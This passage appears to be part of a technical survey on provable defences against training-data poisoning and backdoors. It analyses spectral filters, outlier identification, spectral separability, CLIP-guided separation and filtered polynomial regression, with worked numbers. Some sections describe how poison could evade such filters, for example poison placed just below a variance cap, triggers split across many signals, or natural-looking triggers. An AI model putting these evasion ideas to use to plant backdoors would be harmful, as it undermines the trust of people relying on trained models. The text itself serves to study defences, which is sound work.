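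Using a separate random draw to decide whether to remove each point makes the outcome much more predictable. In the textbook's exercise on this method, the probability of losing more than 3ε|S| clean points is exponentially small in ε|S|. The proof uses the exponential of η(2 × poison left + clean points removed), where η is a small positive number. With independent draws, the expected value of this quantity never rises for any η up to 0.48. With 500 poisoned points, it starts at e^(1,000η), and losing more than 1,500 clean points would take it above e^(1,500η). The probability of such a loss is therefore at most e^(−500η), which is below 10^(−104) when η = 0.48.

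Such a small probability suggests that the limit of 1,500 is higher than necessary. Counting each poisoned point 1.1 times instead of twice, with η = 0.09, shows that the filter loses more than 650 clean points with probability at most about 1 in 8,000. Removing points independently therefore keeps the clean loss close to the 500 allowed in expectation.

The defender doesn't need randomness if they can work with weighted data. Instead of removing each point with probability f(x)/f_max, a weighted filter multiplies the point's weight by 1 − f(x)/f_max. In every round, the clean points lose no more total weight than the poisoned points do. The poisoned points have only 500 points' worth of weight in total, so the clean points are certain to lose no more than that.

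That loss may be spread thinly over many clean points. A defender who needs a definite list could drop every point that has lost at least half its weight. This removes at most 1,000 clean points, because each accounts for at least half a point of the 500 lost. The weighted filter can also be slow. The University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) proves that it takes at most 2εn + 1 rounds, or 1,001 in the running example. Discarding extremely distant points beforehand can shorten the run, but may remove up to εn/10 more clean points, or 50 here.

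Stronger assumptions reduce the loss further. If the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a filter can calculate how many clean points to expect beyond any distance along v. The textbook's filter finds a distance beyond which there are several times more points than expected and removes everything past it. Fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are clean, so the filter removes less than half as many clean points as poisoned ones, or fewer than 250 in total. Representations from a network rarely justify the Gaussian assumption.

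### Why the filter ignores most scores

Step 3 of the algorithm sets all but the top scores to zero. This matters because there are many low scores, and together they can add up to more than the scores of the poisoned points.

Suppose the 500 poisoned points are only 3.4 units out, which raises the variance along v to 1.5. A poisoned point has a raw score of about 10.5, and an average clean point has about 1.03. But there are 9,500 clean points, so their scores total 9,800, compared with 5,200 for the poisoned points. A filter that used raw scores would remove almost two clean points for every poisoned one, and d would rise. Only about 14 of the 500 highest-scoring points are clean, and they account for about 3% of the group's total score.

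The problem arises only when the variance is close to its clean level. If the variance is 1 + λ, the clean points contribute roughly 1 and the poison roughly λ, so filtering by raw scores tends to remove more poison than clean points when λ is well above 1. But to reach the better error rate of order ε√log(1/ε) for light-tailed data, a filter must continue when λ is much smaller than 1. This is why the textbook warns that raw scores can discard more clean points than poison unless δ is much larger than √ε.

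Filters that use raw scores, such as the Washington lecture's with its cap of at least 11, avoid the problem by stopping early. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis stop at 24 times the bound on the clean variance, and their proof shows why that is safe. If the poison has moved the mean only a little, the clean points' average score is at most 12 times the bound, which is no more than half the overall average. If the poison has moved the mean a lot, the poisoned points must be much farther from the new mean than the clean points are, because far fewer of them have to balance the clean points. Their squared distances then make up most of the total score.

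The drawback is that more poison can remain. With a cap of 24, all 500 poisoned points can stay if they are stacked 22.0 units out, where they move the mean by 1.1. The attack at 22.4 units, which the first filter removed completely, would only just exceed this cap.

### Which clean points go

These guarantees all limit how many clean points the filter removes, but not which ones. A clean point is at risk only if it lies far out along a direction the filter has flagged, so the removed clean points aren't a random sample, and nearly all of the risk falls on unusual ones.

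For heavy-tailed data, the guarantees exclude some of these losses because the proofs treat the rarest clean points as poison. In the running example, that could add 500 rare clean points to the 500 poisoned ones. The Washington lecture's weighted filter still works with this doubled share, but its guarantee then allows the ordinary clean points to lose a total weight equivalent to up to 1,000 points, in addition to the 500 rare points. Removing a rare clean point lowers d, just as removing a poisoned point would.

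*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) gives an example with no attacker, in which measurement errors shift two points far in opposite directions. If the shifts average 0.1 per point over 10,000 points, each of the two moves by 500 units, and together they raise the variance from 1 to about 51. The paper treats such points as outliers. That is reasonable for estimating a mean, but it may not suit a defender who wants to keep rare examples for training.

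A filter can remove a whole subgroup of clean points in the same way. Suppose 100 of the 9,500 clean points form a tight cluster 7 units from the clean mean in some direction, while the others vary little enough in that direction that the clean variance is still 1. The attacker places 500 poisoned points 6 units out on the same side. This raises the variance to 2.7, above a cap of 2, and moves the mean by 0.3. Each clean point in the cluster then scores 6.7² ≈ 45, while each poisoned point scores 5.7² ≈ 32.

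The top 500 scorers are the whole cluster and 400 of the poisoned points. Clean points hold about a quarter of the score, well within the permitted half. But because the cluster's points have the highest score, the filter always removes all 100 of them, and the downstream model trains on no examples from that cluster. The filter removes each of the 400 poisoned points with probability 0.72. About 210 poisoned points remain, the variance drops to 1.3 and the filter stops. This is still a success by the theorem's measure, since d has fallen from 500 to about 310 and the filter has removed only 1% of the clean points.

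How often this happens with real data is unclear. The literature seems to have no direct measurements of which groups lose clean points to a spectral filter, and the closest evidence comes from other methods. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) raises the same concern about outlier detectors, warning that they may flag minority groups significantly more often because what counts as normal behaviour tends to reflect the majority.

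*Picket* (2020), a system for filtering corrupted tables, comes closest to the right measurement. It compares the share of clean examples the filter keeps in majority and minority groups, on two demographic datasets. The difference was below 0.05 for most attributes but larger for some. Even a difference of 0.05 can be large when the filter discards few clean examples overall. If it keeps 95% of the majority's clean examples and 90% of the minority's, the minority loses clean examples at twice the majority's rate.

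Two other studies found that losses from filtering were concentrated in particular groups. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) examined a method that discards the examples with the highest training loss. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labelled by whether they reoffended, and divided it into four groups by label and gender. The smallest group had the highest loss throughout training, so the method would discard its members most often. When they flipped some of the labels, discarding high-loss examples made the model more accurate but less fair by both of their measures.

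*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) instead removed text examples by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction. In each of two datasets, the outliers came mainly from a single class, and in every other group fewer than 1% of the examples counted as outliers. Some of the removed examples were mislabeled, so not all of the discarded data was good. The affected groups weren't simply the ones on which the model did worst, which suggests that a defender can't predict from accuracy alone which groups will lose examples.

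One result for a spectral filter is more reassuring, although it measures the trained model rather than what the filter removed. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied SEVER, which filters the gradients of the training loss, to unpoisoned census records. Accuracy was 0.811 without the filter and 0.812 with it, and the fairness score, which is 1 minus the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates, went from 0.962 to 0.969. But men and women are both large groups, and a filter could remove most of a much smaller group without changing either figure. *RPP* (2026), a study of backdoor detection on imbalanced image datasets, uses an overall false-positive rate to measure how many benign samples a detector wrongly flags. This rate has the same weakness, because it can be low even when the detector flags much of a rare class.

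One remedy is to filter each group separately, so that its members don't look unusual merely because they differ from the majority. Xu and colleagues do this for every combination of class and sensitive attribute. They retrain the model after each proposed removal and use a clean validation set to choose which removals to keep. Separate filtering also makes the count of discarded clean points more informative, since the number lost from each group then depends on the poison in that group. However, the attacker can choose the group labels on the poisoned points. If all 500 poisoned points carry the labels of a group with 100 clean members, they make up 83% of that group, and theorems that require ε to be below one half don't apply to it.

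## When theorems can identify individual poisoned points, and when none can

The filter's guarantees limit how many clean points it discards, but they don't establish that any particular point is poisoned. Statisticians treat identifying outliers as a separate problem from estimating a mean or fitting a line, and they use different measures of failure for it. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) calls identification and robust regression "closely related but not quite identical".

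### Masking and swamping

Outliers can cause an identification rule to miss other outliers, which statisticians call masking, or to flag ordinary points, which they call swamping. If the outliers are poison, masking leaves residual poison and swamping adds to the clean loss.

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, extended this idea to rules for identifying outliers. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, describe two versions. The masking breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make a rule miss an arbitrarily large outlier. The swamping breakdown point is the smallest share that can make it flag an ordinary point as an arbitrarily large outlier.

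A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Schultze and Pawlitschko examine a classical test for data such as the lifetimes of machine parts, which often follow an exponential distribution. The test divides the largest value by the average. If the ratio exceeds a critical value, the test removes the largest value and checks the next largest. But outliers also raise the average, so when k of N points are outliers at the same distant spot, the ratio stays below N/k however far away they are.

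For 10,000 points and a 5% chance of a false alarm on clean data, the critical ratio is about 12.2. So 820 outliers at one spot, or 8.2% of the data, mask one another however far they are from the rest of the data. The critical ratio grows with the sample size, so the masking breakdown point tends to zero. The test's swamping breakdown point, however, is at least one half.

Using a rescaled median instead of the average raises the masking breakdown point to one half as well. Moderate outliers can still escape detection, and Schultze and Pawlitschko measure this with the "largest nonidentifiable outlier". By their formulas, with 500 outliers among 10,000 points, this is about 30 times the clean mean for the classical test and about 13 times for the median version. The cut-off on clean data is already about 12 times the clean mean, so masking weakens the median version very little.

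Similar results hold in several dimensions. In *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules* (1997), Becker and Gather studied how the breakdown points of the underlying estimators affect masking. They later reported in *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* (2000) that estimators with high breakdown points help prevent it. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) proves a theorem about individual points for a rule that uses the minimum covariance determinant estimator, which fits a mean and covariance to the most tightly packed h of the n points. If an attacker replaces fewer than n − h points, the rule still flags every outlier that is extreme enough relative to the original data, whatever else the attacker adds.

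That is close to what a defender wants, but it applies only to extreme points and mostly in low dimensions. Representations often have hundreds of dimensions. The 2010 regression paper notes that the computation needed for high-breakdown methods typically grows exponentially with the dimension, and that most published examples have ten dimensions or fewer.

The definition of an outlier is a bigger obstacle. Davies and Gather define outliers by their position relative to the model for the good observations, so a rare clean point can count as an outlier, while a poisoned point in the middle of the clean data doesn't. A defender who uses an outlier detector to find poison has to assume that the poison lies where clean points are scarce.

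### Spectral separability

Tran and colleagues make an assumption of this kind for backdoors. Let D be the distribution of clean representations and W that of poisoned ones, so that the data follow the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW. Let μ_F be the mean of F and v its direction of greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies two conditions:

- for X drawn from D, the probability that |v·(X − μ_F)| > t is less than ε;
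- for X drawn from W, the probability that |v·(X − μ_F)| < t is less than ε.

In other words, nearly all clean points lie within t of the overall mean along v, and nearly all poisoned points lie beyond it.

By the paper's main lemma, D and W are ε-spectrally separable if neither has variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. The proof shows that v must point roughly from the clean mean towards the poison, then applies Chebyshev's inequality to each group. Let Δ be the difference between the two means and g = |v·Δ| the length of its component along v. The numbers below are for ε = 0.05 and the smallest distance between means that the lemma allows.

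1. The gap between the means alone gives F a variance of at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large.
2. The spread within the two groups adds at most σ² along v, so the variance there is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)g². Comparing this with step 1 gives g² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)), which makes g at least 9.9σ.
3. Along v, the clean mean lies εg ≈ 0.5σ from μ_F, and the poison mean lies (1 − ε)g ≈ 9.4σ from it on the other side.
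4. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most an ε share of either group lies more than σ/√ε ≈ 4.5σ from its own mean. A threshold of about 4.97σ leaves just enough room on both sides.

The lemma's constant of 6 is too small for larger values of ε. Tran and colleagues state the lemma for any ε below one half, but a one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and ε = 0.4 contradicts it. Half the clean points are at −2.55 and half at −0.55, while half the poisoned points are at 1.32 and half at 3.32. The means are 3.87 apart, as the lemma requires, and the overall mean is zero. But half the clean points are farther from zero than half the poisoned points, so no threshold on that distance separates the two groups as well as the lemma states. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", and a larger one repairs the result for any fixed ε below one half.

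The lemma applies to whole distributions, but a defender has a finite sample. The paper's finite-sample version requires a squared gap of 10σ²/ε and holds with probability at least 9/10. It also assumes that no representation is much longer than is typical for its group, and that the sample size is of order d log n/ε. In the running example, d log n/ε is about 92,000, leaving out the constant factor, and the defender has 10,000 points.

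### A wider gap than a filter needs

In the running example, the lemma requires the means to be √(6/0.05) ≈ 11σ apart, but a filter with a variance cap of 2 can leave all 500 poisoned points at the same location, 4.7σ from the clean mean. Both distances grow as 1/√ε, so the gap remains when poison is rarer. At a poison share of 0.5%, they are 35σ and 14σ. A tight cluster of poison between these distances pushes the variance above the filter's cap, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that a threshold can separate it from the clean points.

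The lemma has to cover awkward distributions, but well-behaved ones separate at much smaller gaps. If both groups were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a gap of 3.8σ would satisfy the definition. That gap would raise the variance along v to only 1.7, so a filter with a cap of 2 would stop at once and keep all 500 poisoned points, even though a threshold along v would put more than 95% of them on one side.

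Measurements by Tran and colleagues suggest that real backdoored images can separate from clean ones without meeting the lemma's condition. For two attacks, they report how far the poison moved the mean representation and how widely the clean representations spread. If each attack used 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots, the gaps between the poisoned and clean means were at most about 4.0σ and 5.6σ, while the lemma requires 8.1σ at that share of poison. The clear separation in the plots must therefore come from some regularity in the representations that the lemma doesn't assume.

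### What the definition permits

Even when two groups are spectrally separable, the threshold can sort them poorly. Applied literally to the running example, the definition allows up to 24 of the 500 poisoned points to fall below the threshold and up to 474 of the 9,500 clean points to lie above it. Clean points may therefore make up about half of everything above the threshold, because 5% of the clean points is as many points as 95% of the poisoned ones.

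The defender doesn't know the threshold either. The algorithm scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along v, then removes the highest-scoring points. The number it removes is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned points. With a correct bound of 500, it removes 750 points, so at least 250 of them must be clean, even if every poisoned point outranks every clean one.

In the worst case, the 475 clean points above the threshold have the highest scores. They take up 475 of the 750 removals, so only 275 poisoned points are removed and 225 remain. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of removals.

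| Points removed | Perfect ranking: poison left | Perfect ranking: clean points lost | Worst case: poison left | Worst case: clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| 750 | 0 | 250 | 225 | 475 |
| 950 | 0 | 450 | 25 | 475 |

These figures follow from the definition, not from an experiment. On CIFAR-10, the method usually left far fewer poisoned images than the worst case allows. Tran and colleagues write that removing the top ε share of points is "essentially guaranteed" to remove all the poison, but the first row shows that the definition alone allows this removal to miss 95% of it.

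A wider gap between the means gives a better guarantee. The means must be about 21σ apart for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee that all but about 48 clean points fall below the threshold and 95% of the poison falls above it. Lighter tails help far more than a wider gap. With Gaussian data, a gap of 11σ separates the groups almost perfectly, since a clean point would need to deviate by about 5σ to cross the threshold.

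The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, poisoned points split between two tight clusters, 15σ from the clean mean on opposite sides, have the same mean as the clean data and so fail the condition. A score based on squared distance still ranks them above nearly all clean points.

### Other guarantees of the same form

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, apply a similar idea to input gradients, which are vectors that record how a change in each pixel would change the network's loss. They argue that a backdoored network relies heavily on the trigger, so the gradients of poisoned images should share a component resembling it. They model the gradient of a clean image as Gaussian noise with variance η in every direction, and the gradient of a poisoned image as the same noise plus a fixed signal s.

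Under this model, the average of zzᵀ over all gradients z is ηI + εssᵀ. The variance is η in every direction perpendicular to s and η + ε‖s‖² along s, so the top eigenvector points along the signal. The defence projects each gradient onto that eigenvector and splits the results into two clusters. A second theorem limits the number of points that end up in the wrong cluster. For N points in d dimensions and any precision a between 0 and 1, the number of errors is at most

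c₂Na(1/‖s‖ + η/(ε‖s‖³)),

except with probability at most 2d·exp(−c₁Na²(ε‖s‖² + η)/(1 + ε‖s‖² + η)), where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants.

Chan and Ong point out that the error bound shrinks towards zero as the signal grows, but the theorem also assumes that every gradient has length 1, which keeps ‖s‖ at or below 1 under the signal-plus-noise model. In the best case, ‖s‖ = 1 and the noise is negligible. With both constants set to 1, 95% confidence then requires a ≈ 0.16 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. The bound therefore allows about 1,600 errors, over three times the number of poisoned points, so a method that found no poison would satisfy it. The theorem doesn't explain why the method caught between 84% and 100% of the poisoned images in the paper's 18 main experiments.

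The model also requires all the poison to share one signal. An attacker could divide the 500 images among ten unrelated triggers, and each signal would then raise the variance by only a tenth as much.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent guarantee and states its conditions explicitly. Its defence scores each training image with two models. The first is CLIP, a public model trained on pairs of images and captions. If CLIP gives an image's label a low probability, the label may be false. The second is the suspect network after a few epochs of training. If this network is unusually confident in an image's label, the image may carry a trigger with its label left correct, which researchers call a clean-label attack. The defence flags an image if either score ranks in the most suspicious fraction σ₂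 of images.

The theorem assumes that the CLIP score misses at most a share α of the falsely labelled poison, and that the two scores together flag at most a share β of clean images. It bounds how far the results on a finite sample can differ from these rates. For any margin h, if there are n falsely labelled poisoned images, the probability that the share caught falls below 1 − α − h is at most exp(−2nh²). The same kind of bound applies to clean-label poison and to false positives.

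For 500 falsely labelled images, α = 0.05 and h = 0.05, the probability is 8%, so with 92% confidence the defence misses at most 50 of the 500. If β is also 0.05, it flags at most 7% of the 9,500 clean images, or 665, except with probability 0.0005. Together these bounds limit both how much poison remains and how many clean images are lost, which none of the bounds on a mean do. But the guarantee comes almost entirely from the assumed values of α and β, and the theorem adds only the allowance for sampling error.

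The defender doesn't know those values. Xu and colleagues note that estimating them would take a separate set of examples already known to be clean or poisoned. The choice of σ₂ also limits how small α can be. The theorem doesn't require knowing the poisoning rate, but a CLIP threshold that flags 2% of 10,000 images can catch at most 200 of the 500 poisoned ones, so α is at least 0.6.

The authors acknowledge that the theorem assumes the scoring models are fixed independently of the images they score, whereas the defence in their experiments trains the suspect network on the same images it scores. They also write that the theorem makes no guarantee about the attack success rate or ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning, and that coordinated or adaptive poison may violate its assumptions. When they tested a clean-label attack designed to evade the suspect network's score, many triggered images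 escaped detection. Most of those carried only a faint trigger, and the defence still kept the final attack success rate to at most 2.4%.

All of these results assume something about the poison, such as a distant mean, a shared gradient or a suspicious score, and an attacker can choose poison that violates the assumption. The theorems about means assume only that the clean data are stable. An attacker can't falsify that assumption, so these theorems hold wherever the poisoned points are placed.

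### Two explanations of the same data

Without an assumption about the poison, it can be impossible to identify the poisoned points even when the mean is easy to estimate. Suppose the data are 9,000 zeros, 500 copies of 4.47 and 500 copies of −4.47. An attacker could have added either the negative points or the positive points, and the rest would be clean. In both cases the 9,500 clean points have variance just under 1, so both explanations satisfy the bounded-variance assumption with ε = 0.05.

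The data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however long it runs. A defender who removes only the positive points has either removed all the poison or removed 500 clean points and kept all the poison. In this example, any method that guarantees removing all the poison must remove both groups, including 500 clean points. A filter's expected loss of up to 500 clean points is therefore not just a flaw of the algorithm.

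The mean can still be estimated. It is 0.24 in one explanation and −0.24 in the other, so an estimate of zero is off by 0.24 in both. That is about the size of the error bound in the theorems, which is of order σ√ε.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a general way to build such examples. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If this distance is ε, one can draw pairs of points, one from each distribution, so that the two points in a pair differ with probability ε. An attacker who swaps the first point of each pair for the second changes only about an ε share of the data, and the result is exactly an honest sample from the second distribution. The lecture uses this construction to show that an estimator that withstands poison also withstands a slightly wrong model of the clean data. For a defender trying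 to identify poison, it means that poisoned data can look exactly like clean data from a slightly different source.

The problem remains even when the data has thin tails. Two Gaussians with variance 1 are 0.05 apart in total variation when their means differ by 0.125, so an attacker can turn a sample from the first into a sample from the second by replacing about 500 of 10,000 points. The attacker removes points mostly from the left side and adds new ones on the right, all within the normal range of the data.

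Even a defender who knew both distributions could tell little about whether any one point was poisoned. About 11% of the points one standard deviation to the right of the original mean are poison, and about 21% are at two standard deviations. A point is more likely to be poison than clean only beyond 5.6 standard deviations, and a sample of 10,000 almost never includes a point that far out. The attack moves the mean by 0.125 standard deviations, so it is harmless by the standard of robust estimation.

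### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Representations aren't drawn from two known Gaussians, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an artificial trigger need not stand out in real images. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to an image of something else made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear on what grounds a detector should flag it.

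Even a model trained on entirely clean data can have triggers that an attacker could use. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and the paper cites earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models classify images as deer. A defence that removed every such pattern from the training data would also remove legitimate images of tennis balls and deer.

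These demonstrations show that a trigger can resemble a natural feature, but they don't prove that every trigger does. A coloured square in one corner of 500 images, for example, is much easier to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack, because the data alone don't determine which features are malicious. They examine four assumptions that existing defences make, often without stating them.

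| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations | The attacker designs poison whose representations overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger has a known structure, such as a small size | The attacker uses a large but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker uses suitable images with correct labels |
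| Features more common than the attacker's budget are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few training examples |

Spectral separability belongs in the first row. Unlike the others, the last assumption concerns only the clean data, and it supports certified defences that no attack within the budget can defeat. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, such defences stay accurate only if they certify against a small number of poisoned examples.

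### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to violate. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image contains a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k other training examples have it. A higher output means more confidence in the example's given label. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such example. They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples.

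The authors make this assumption because a backdoor has to work. The model should give triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained on all the poisoned examples but not when trained on none, so its output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and the authors see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker trigger.

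To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack and fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that uses the training images a network saw to predict its output on an example. The weights estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other. If p images are poisoned, the defence looks for the group of p images whose members most increase the output on one another. A lemma shows that this group is exactly the poisoned set if δ > 2pC√r·n^(1/4), where r bounds the datamodel's mean squared error, n is the size of the training set and C is an unspecified constant.

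This is the strongest guarantee in this section, because it removes all the poisoned images and no clean ones. But its condition is hard to meet. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, δ must exceed about 22,000 × C√r, so unless C is very small, the datamodel would have to be almost perfect. The search is also NP-hard, and the defender doesn't know p. The authors therefore run a local search many times for several group sizes and score each image by how often it appears in the results. The lemma doesn't cover this approximation.

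They also tested the assumption in eight attacks by using the known poisoned set to estimate the trigger's strength at every training example. In seven attacks, a random poisoned image had a higher estimate than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, in which 5% of the images were poisoned, the figure was 61%. The models were trained on random 50% subsets of the data, and half of the poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding one more had no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the figure to 99%.

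This failure shows a gap in the argument for the assumption. If a backdoor works, the output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples, but the lemma requires the trigger to be strongest at the number that the random subsets contain. The authors could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know, and might instead remove the examples of a strong natural feature. Those would be clean points from a single subgroup, like the cluster of 100 clean points that a spectral filter can remove entirely.

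### When the poison shapes the representation

Theorems about representations treat the vectors as given, but the network that computes them was usually trained on the poisoned data. In Tran and colleagues' method, the defender first trains a network on the contaminated dataset and then looks for outliers among the network's representations. The 500 poisoned images can therefore influence all 10,000 vectors, including those of the clean images.

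Hopkins and colleagues point out that if the poison makes the network learn a distorted representation, clean and poisoned examples may no longer be geometrically distinguishable, and this defence's filter "provides no guarantee". They call defending against such attacks an open problem. The lemma on spectral separability still holds, but the attacker has helped determine the gap Δ and the variance σ² to which it applies.

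The problem extends to the theorems about means, which assume that the clean points are stable. An attacker can't change this when the points are fixed measurements, but can affect the clean points' spread when they are outputs of a network trained on the poison. A filter that assumes the clean variance is known could then stop too late, discarding clean points that look too spread out, or stop too early if the poison has pulled the groups together.

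A defender could avoid this by computing representations with a network trained only on trusted data. The poison then can't alter the clean vectors, so assumptions about those vectors don't depend on it. But nothing in that training would teach the network to amplify the trigger, the way Tran and colleagues' networks did, so the poison may not stand out.

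## What theorems promise about the accuracy of a model trained after filtering

A defender who can't tell which points are poisoned may still be able to train an accurate model on the data. Ordinary test error depends on how much the remaining poison can change the fitted model, and for some simple models a filter's guarantee also limits this change.

### Where an error of 2ε comes from

Theorems about classification add labels to the strong contamination model. Each clean example consists of an input x, drawn from a distribution D, and a label f(x), which is +1 or −1. The function f is unknown but belongs to a known class, such as the halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. In this version, called bounded contamination, the attacker can alter both inputs and labels. The defender wants a classifier that disagrees with f on as few fresh inputs from D as possible.

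In principle, the defender could achieve this without a filter by searching the whole class for the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the contaminated data. In the running example, f makes at most 500 mistakes, all on poisoned points, so the function that the search finds also makes at most 500. But as Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, those mistakes might all fall on clean points, and the function might also be wrong about the 500 clean points that the attacker removed. It could then be wrong on 1,000 of the original 10,000 clean points, which is 10%, or 2ε. With enough data, its error on fresh inputs is about the same.

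This search is NP-hard even for halfspaces. Polynomial regression is a faster substitute. It fits a low-degree polynomial p to the labels by minimising the average of |y − p(x)|, then classifies each input by whether p(x) is above or below a cut-off. False labels do limited damage because flipping a label changes |y − p(x)| by at most 2, but extreme inputs can add an unlimited amount of error. If p contains the term x³, a single poisoned point at x = 100 can add a million to the total error, or 100 to the average over 10,000 points. The polynomial that best fits the clean data may then fit the full training set badly.

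### The iterative polynomial filter

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) protects the regression with a filter that examines only the inputs. The filter needs a reference sample, a set of unlabelled inputs from D that the attacker hasn't touched. It also needs D to be hypercontractive, which means a low-degree polynomial with a small average size on D also has limited higher moments. Gaussian and log-concave distributions qualify, but distributions with very heavy tails don't.

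The defender chooses a degree ℓ, a tolerance t and a number R that sets how selective the filter is. Let m be the number of clean points originally drawn. The filter then works as follows:

1. Consider all polynomials of degree at most ℓ that are small on the reference sample, with an average absolute value of at most t/(2R) and a bounded average square.
2. Discard every input at which any of these polynomials exceeds a fixed large bound.
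3. Find the polynomial p among them with the largest total over the remaining data. If the total is at most tm, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the lowest threshold for |p| that at least R times as many data points exceed as the reference sample predicts, plus a small margin. Remove the points above it and return to step 3.

This filter compares the data with actual clean inputs and can detect any excess that a low-degree polynomial reveals. A spectral filter instead compares the variance in one direction with an assumed clean level.

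Step 4 can always find a threshold. If the data were below R times the prediction plus the margin at every threshold, summing over all thresholds would put the total of |p| below (R × t/(2R) + t/2)m = tm, and the filter would already have stopped at step 3.

When both samples are large enough, the filter has two guarantees, each with high probability:

- The number of clean points removed is at most 1/R of all the points removed, plus tm/2.
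- If a polynomial of degree at most ℓ has an average absolute value of at most t/(4R) under D, its total over the filtered data is at most tm.

The limit on how many clean points are lost comes from step 4. The clean data resemble the reference sample, so each batch contains at least R times as many points in total as clean points. The extra tm/2 covers clean points lost in step 2.

### Why the remaining poison does little harm

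Suppose a low-degree polynomial p* approximates f closely on clean inputs. Since f is always +1 or −1, p*² is usually close to 1 on those inputs, so the polynomial q = p*² − 1 is small on average. Its degree is twice that of p*, and a filter run at that degree keeps the sum of q over the filtered data small.

Klivans and colleagues note that the filtered set "might still contain many outliers", but the limit on q makes them fairly harmless. Suppose 200 poisoned points remain, the total of q over all the filtered data is at most 20, and the clean points contribute at least −20 to that total. The poisoned points then contribute at most 40, so on them p*² averages at most 1.2 and |p*| averages at most about 1.1. Each poisoned point therefore adds at most about 2.1, on average, to the total of |y − p*(x)|, while a clean input with a flipped label adds about 2. After filtering, poisoned points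 can do only about as much harm, wherever they lie, as false labels on ordinary inputs, which polynomial regression can tolerate.

The regression chooses the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error, so it fits the filtered data at least as well as p* does. A cut-off drawn at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies a point with probability at most |y − p(x)|/2, and the best cut-off does no worse than a random one. The number of mistakes on the filtered data is therefore at most the number of poisoned points left, plus a small excess. To bound the mistakes on the original 10,000 clean points, the proof adds three numbers:

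- the mistakes on the filtered data, which are at most the number of poisoned points left;
- the clean points that the filter removed, in case the model gets them all wrong;
- the clean points that the attacker replaced, in case the model gets them all wrong too.

With R = 2, the filter removes no more clean points than poisoned ones, apart from the small slack. The poisoned points left and the clean points removed therefore add up to at most about 500, and the attacker replaced another 500. The theorem bounds the test error by 2ε + κ, where κ is a small excess that the defender chooses. The defender doesn't need to know ε. If even the best function in the class gets some of the clean labels wrong, the bound rises by that function's error rate.

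The number of poisoned points left plus clean points removed is the same quantity d that the textbook's randomized filter keeps from rising in expectation. Here d contributes directly to a bound on test error, and leaving a poisoned point raises the bound as much as removing a clean one. If the filter removed all the poisoned points and no clean ones, the bound would fall to 5%. If it removed nothing because no polynomial was too large, the bound would be 10%. So the filter lets a faster algorithm match the guarantee of an exhaustive search over unfiltered data, but it doesn't improve on that guarantee.

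The faster algorithm still needs a number of clean examples that grows as d^(4ℓ+1)/κ⁶, where d is the dimension and ℓ is the degree. For 500 dimensions, degree 1 and κ = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples, leaving out constants. Halfspaces need a far higher degree, and so even more examples. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for 10,000 poisoned representations. It is still a large theoretical advance, because earlier algorithms for intersections of k halfspaces either had an error of at least 4ε or took time exponential in a power of k.

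### The price of losing fewer clean points

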